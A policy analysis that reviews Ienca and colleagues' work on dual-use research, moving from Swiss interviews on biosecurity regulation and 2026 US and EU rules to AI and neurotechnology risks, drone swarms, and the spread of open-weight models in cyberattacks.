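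All 19 interviewees knew about the dual-use debate, but almost none had thought about how someone might misuse their own work. One realised during the interview that a current project might have dual-use potential, because it had found strains of a dangerous pathogen that one detection method would miss. None of the interviewees' projects met the official American definition of dual-use research of concern, which suggests that such a definition can falsely reassure scientists.

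Seventeen of the 19 interviewees favoured some form of regulation. Of the ten who specified a form, five chose grant agencies, three an independent advisory board, one controls on publication and one government intervention. Ienca and Vayena later wrote that Swiss researchers favour regulation "especially via external advisory boards", but more of these interviewees chose grant agencies. That preference better fits the proposal for a biosecurity section in grant applications. Fourteen interviewees also wanted ethics courses that cover biosecurity, and none reported any training in dual use.

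Some of the interview answers count against the 2018 plan. One scientist doubted that strict rules in one country could prevent the same research elsewhere. Another wanted an independent body above the journals to handle sensitive results, because "there has to be one superior level". Many thought individuals and small groups were unlikely to carry out a serious biological attack, since they would need expensive facilities and laboratory experience. That is a reason to worry less about home biologists, although the interviews took place before CRISPR gene editing became common.

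Engel-Glatter and Ienca conclude that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough, because scientists have little interest in delaying or stopping promising research. The 2018 plan includes laws and funding conditions, but it still relies heavily on the goodwill of scientists, despite this conflict of interest.

The study is small, and Engel-Glatter and Ienca say that it can't represent scientists in general. The invitation mentioned biosafety and biosecurity, so it may have attracted people who already cared about them. An earlier American survey by the National Academies went to 10,000 scientists, and 1,570 completed it. According to Engel-Glatter and Ienca, most of those respondents opposed regulation.

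These limits also affect the case for Swiss leadership. Ienca and Vayena argue that Switzerland could lead in promoting global governance because of its neutrality, its tradition of research on security policy and the higher awareness among its scientists. The evidence for higher awareness comes from comparing the 19 interviews with foreign studies from 2005 to 2009. Those studies came before the H5N1 controversy, which the interviewees said they had followed in the media, so scientists in other countries might have been just as aware by 2012. The sample also included people from various countries, so many of the interviewees weren't necessarily Swiss.

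There is better evidence that Swiss institutions were interested. *Misuse potential and biosecurity in life sciences research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2017) is a discussion document for the Swiss Academies that scientists asked for at three workshops in 2016, and the Federal Office of Public Health supported it. This is the kind of bottom-up governance that Ienca and Vayena recommend, though the document isn't binding. Neutrality could help Switzerland host talks between rival states, but it gives the country no power over laboratories abroad.

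### American and European rules in 2026

In May 2025, American oversight looked fairly distributed. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching law on laboratory biosafety. Apart from rules on certain listed agents and toxins, most of this oversight didn't apply to privately funded research.

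The United States Government policy that replaced the DURC rules in July 2026 keeps local reviewers but gives the federal government more control. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal could involve dangerous gain-of-function research. If it could, they and a local committee of at least five members weigh its risks and benefits before the scientists apply for funding. A single national board then reviews proposals that an agency is considering funding. The Executive Office of the President has the final say on how every agency implements the policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

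The policy's requirement for continued review after research begins addresses the Collingridge dilemma better than the 2018 plan does. Scientists must keep reassessing their work and stop if it becomes more dangerous than expected, and the local committee must check approved projects at least once a year.

But the policy largely fails to address the three trends. It mostly covers biological agents, it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, and its funding ban doesn't affect amateurs who pay for their own experiments. It leaves privately funded research to a working group, which will consider further rules.

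Scientists disagree about whether the policy is an improvement. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that it could make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Agencies were supposed to clarify the details by mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still showed the NIH's guidance as pending in late November.

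Two other American measures are closer to what Ienca and Vayena proposed. A draft policy in the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would strengthen the biosafety committees at research institutions and extend the NIH's biosafety rules to all biohazards. By July 2027, new rules will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, and by October 2027 the same requirement will cover benchtop machines that make DNA. Like the registry, these rules control research through equipment, but they apply when someone buys it, and they don't bind hobbyists without federal funding.

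The European Union is considering a more central approach. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes mainly as a plan to make the health biotechnology industry more competitive. The proposal also includes controls on a list of sensitive technologies and synthetic DNA sequences. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, wants the authorities to license the people who may receive these products, as they do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. That would be stricter than the registry, because buyers would need permission as well as an entry on a list.

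None of this was law by the autumn of 2026. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and the Council of the EU was still circulating working papers on it in mid-September, according to Austrian Parliament records.

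## How Ienca carried the argument over to artificial intelligence

Ienca and Vayena's December 2018 review of dual-use research has only a few lines on artificial intelligence (AI). They write that AI could make both cyberattacks and the responses to them faster, more precise and more disruptive, which might lead to a cyber arms race. Ienca discussed AI at more length in two other texts. One argues for giving many people access to AI. In the other, Ienca and Jean-Marc Rickli worry about what some people would do with that access.

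### The case for wide access

The earlier text, *Democratizing cognitive technology* (Ienca, 2018), came out in June 2018. It groups AI and neurotechnology as "cognitive technology" because both can assist or extend human thinking. Ienca rejects leaving this technology to the market because governments would then put off managing the risks until people already depended on it, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. He also rejects strict regulation because it could deprive society of the benefits, and an undemocratic government could use it to concentrate power.

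He proposes "democratization" instead, with six principles. Control of the technology should not be centralised, everyone should have access to its designs, and the public should be able to understand how it works. Developers should exclude no group and should involve users in the design. The last principle, convergence, is that different tools should work together and that AI and neurotechnology should grow closer.

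Ienca hopes that shared control and open designs will prevent domination. He quotes Elon Musk's argument that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an "AI superpower". Broad access may keep a government or company from gaining a monopoly, but a fraudster can do harm without one.

The paper also conflates democratisation with openness. Ienca defines democratisation as group decision-making about a technology, with equality among the participants and fair access for all of them. Openness means handing out the designs. A city could let its residents vote on how the police use face recognition without giving anyone the software, and the vote would not create the new opportunities for misuse that publishing the software would.

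Ienca acknowledges a drawback of openness, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that it could intensify a race in which developers accept greater risks to finish first. He leaves the question of how much openness is best to further research. One of his examples of openness was OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and now keeps its most capable models closed.

### Five problems in two technologies

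Ienca published the chapter with Rickli in 2021 in *Clinical Neurotechnology meets Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Friedrich, Wolkenstein and colleagues. Rickli and Ienca discuss the same five problems for each technology: biased data and accountability, manipulation, social control, military use, and wide access.

An AI system could recognise faces and generate fake video of them, while a BCI in the form of an EEG headset could record brain activity and stimulate the brain with a weak current.

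A face-recognition system and a headset that decodes brain signals with machine learning would both inherit faults from their training data. A 2012 study that Ienca cites found that commercial face-recognition programs performed 5–10% worse on African Americans than on white people, and the headset could misread some users for the same reason. Responsibility is harder to assign with the headset. Engineers may be unable to explain why the face-recognition system matched a face, but it is clear that a machine made the match. If the headset's software adjusts its user's commands to a wheelchair and the wheelchair hits someone, a court may be unable to tell whether the user or the software was responsible.

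The AI system would manipulate people through what they see and hear. Tools for this already existed when Rickli and Ienca wrote. A desktop program for making fake videos came out in January 2018, and Baidu's software could clone a voice from 3.7 seconds of audio. The headset might instead alter brain activity directly, but the evidence for that kind of manipulation comes from more invasive methods. Rickli and Ienca cite an experiment that used laser light to erase and restore memories in rats, and reports that deep brain stimulation had unintended side effects in some patients, making them more impulsive or changing their taste in music.

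China has used both artificial intelligence and neurotechnology for social control. In one city, police ran a face-recognition system more than 500,000 times in a month in 2019 to check whether residents were Uighurs, a minority from the west of the country. The *South China Morning Post* reported the use of EEG headsets to detect emotional changes in production-line workers, soldiers and the drivers of high-speed trains. Cameras can watch people without their knowledge, whereas headsets have to be put on them, but wearers can't easily hold back what the signals reveal.

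An army could use the AI system to pick out targets and the headset to alert a soldier to danger or steer a drone. In *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, Jolivet expects brain-machine interfaces to be essential to developing land-based military drones.

The comparison is least convincing for access. Rickli and Ienca note that AI code is often public and that simple EEG headsets start at about €120. But anyone can copy software at almost no cost, while a factory has to build each headset. The most advanced neurotechnology mostly still requires surgery, according to *In focus*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where Rickli works. That makes it harder for a criminal to obtain than an AI model, which can be downloaded. Rickli and Ienca's warning about future weapons that could "capture minds" refers to methods such as coercive brain stimulation,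 which cheap EEG headsets can't perform.

Wider access to AI models also creates more potential attackers, since anyone who downloads a model can use it against strangers, whereas a headset mostly affects the brain of the person who buys it, so more headsets mean more potential victims. The parallel with AI holds better for mental privacy than for mental integrity, because brain recordings and the software that decodes them are as easy to copy as any other file.

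Even neurotechnology alone is too varied for one set of rules. In *Neurotechnologies the new frontier for international governance*, Chavarriaga et al. (2023) point out that its medical, military and consumer uses need very different oversight.

The two technologies can also be combined in one device. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski warns that AI-assisted BCIs may weaken soldiers' autonomy and push their reasoning towards "algorithmic logic". Ienca suggested in 2018 that such convergence might eventually give individuals "ultimate control and protection" against malevolent uses. He doesn't explain how, and a soldier under orders seems unlikely to have that control.

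### Horizontal and vertical proliferation

Rickli and Ienca use "horizontal proliferation" for the spread of a technology from supervised settings, such as clinics and research laboratories, into other sectors, including the military, as when an EEG headset moves from a hospital to a factory. "Vertical proliferation" is the spread between states, non-state groups and individuals, in either direction, as when attackers reused American intelligence code against Merck. Specialists in nuclear weapons use the terms differently. They speak of horizontal proliferation when more states acquire the weapons, and vertical proliferation when a state adds to its own arsenal.

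The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Rickli and Ienca describe consumer neurotechnology as largely unregulated, and a legislature could respond to that horizontal spread by extending some of the rules for medical devices. Vertical spread is harder to control because criminal groups won't seek regulatory approval. Rickli and Ienca give the example of Islamic State, which dropped grenades from drones during the battle of Mosul in 2017 and allegedly killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers a week. They acknowledge that these attacks did not involve AI, but expect terrorists to adopt AI in much the same way.

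### From drone swarms to striking first

The chapter's boldest argument is about AI weapons and has no counterpart for neurotechnology. AI allows many drones to attack at once and overwhelm a defence, so attack becomes cheaper and more effective than defence. If swarms also make it impossible for a state to retaliate after a nuclear attack, deterrence gives way to pre-emptive strikes. Rickli and Ienca expect this to encourage arms races and escalation, and to violate the UN Charter's limits on the use of force.

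Their evidence that swarms work in war is thin. In the one military example, a Pentagon test in 2016, 103 small drones dealt autonomously with four objectives. The larger swarms they mention, of 1,374 and 2,018 drones, set records for two companies in 2018 but did not face enemy fire.

It is also unclear whether cheap drones favour attackers overall. A defender who uses an expensive missile against every cheap drone will run out of money first, but defenders can use cheap drones and AI too. Ienca and Vayena had allowed for this when they wrote that AI would speed up responses as well as attacks. The chapter does not compare costs.

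The step to nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the argument. Rickli and Ienca attribute stability since the Second World War to the "supremacy of the defensive", especially the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a country can retaliate without strong defences if some of its weapons survive a first strike and get through the enemy's defences, and swarms that overwhelm defences would make getting through easier. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find submarines at sea, and large numbers of small drones wouldn't obviously help with that. Bombers are more exposed, and in June 2025 Ukraine used small drones launched from lorries to damage Russian long-range bombers on their airfields. That supports the narrower claim that drones endanger the parts of a nuclear force that are in the open.

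An advantage for attackers also does not mean that "the only way to protect yourself is by attacking first". A first strike protects a state only if it disarms the enemy, and thousands of cheap drones in scattered warehouses are hard to destroy in advance. The threatened state could also protect itself by dispersing or hiding its forces.

Rickli and Ienca also have a simpler argument against fully autonomous weapons, which is that they make it easier to decide to use force and harder to hold anyone accountable for it. This argument doesn't depend on swarms. In 2018 Ienca had called the campaign for a global ban on these weapons, supported by more than 1,000 AI experts, one of the most restrictive approaches to dual use. He looked for a middle way but didn't say which autonomous weapons it would permit.

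Governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Rules that required a person to approve each target would help with accountability, but they would do less about swarms, which can overwhelm a defence just as well with that approval.

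### General AI and the forecasts

Rickli and Ienca wrote that general AI, which could adapt to any task, was "still decades away", citing a survey of experts whose median estimate was 45 years. Their claim now looks much too confident. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

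Success in mathematics isn't the same as general AI. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work to see whether they could automate the organisation, and concluded "not yet".

The chapter's risk arguments don't depend on when it was written, because Rickli and Ienca limited themselves to narrow AI, which they describe as software that performs a single task. Some of their examples already fit that definition poorly, including the text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, an early relative of models that now write essays and computer code and do many other tasks. This range of uses makes dual use harder to manage than they supposed. A regulator can restrict a program that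 only recognises faces, but the same general-purpose model may write a hospital's letters and help a burglar.

### How widely AI has spread

The chapter's prediction about vertical proliferation has held up better. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A company that keeps a dangerous ability to itself may therefore delay its spread by only about half a year.

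Browser developers often publish a security fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In another Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had one such model, GLM-5.3, do this for six releases of Firefox. It produced a working attack for each, at a cost of roughly $1,000, and a victim would only have had to click once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that this was a controlled test, but Rickli and Ienca expected this sort of fall in cost to attract new attackers.

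On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers used cheap open models. Others bought illicitly resold access to models, so keeping a model closed doesn't fully prevent misuse. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

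In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) treats the many serious software flaws disclosed in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But Lambert's best guess is that defenders are now putting more people and resources into repairs. So far this looks more like the two-sided contest that Ienca and Vayena described in 2018 than the clear advantage for attackers described in the 2021 chapter.

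### Governance without a mechanism

Rickli and Ienca call for global governance of both technologies that includes governments, companies, scientists and civil society, and that can adapt quickly. They don't specify who would write the rules, what the rules would require or who would enforce them. Rickli (2020) was a little more specific about neurotechnology, asking for a governance system for brain data and regulation of military uses, but those measures wouldn't cover most AI.

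They also leave Ienca's earlier argument for openness unsettled. They call the democratisation of cognitive technology "laudable", but warn that more users and less visible use make misuse more likely. Both statements can be true, but a regulator still has to decide whether a company may publish a model that can break into browsers, and neither the chapter nor the 2018 paper provides a test for that.

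The proposal that researchers disclose possible harms during peer review, which Ienca and Vayena had endorsed, reached AI research. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects on society. The checklist makes authors think about misuse, but it applies only to people who submit papers, and a company can release a model without submitting one.

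Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024) go further in *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models*, where they propose adapting the DURC rules to large language models. They argue that the life sciences criteria can be redefined for the purpose, but this would take a lot of redefining, because almost any capable general-purpose model would meet the WHO's test of being easy to misapply. The 2014 American policy was narrower because it listed particular agents and toxins. For AI, the list might instead cover dangerous abilities, such as building attacks from unreleased security fixes. Evaluators would have to check an open-weight model against it before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
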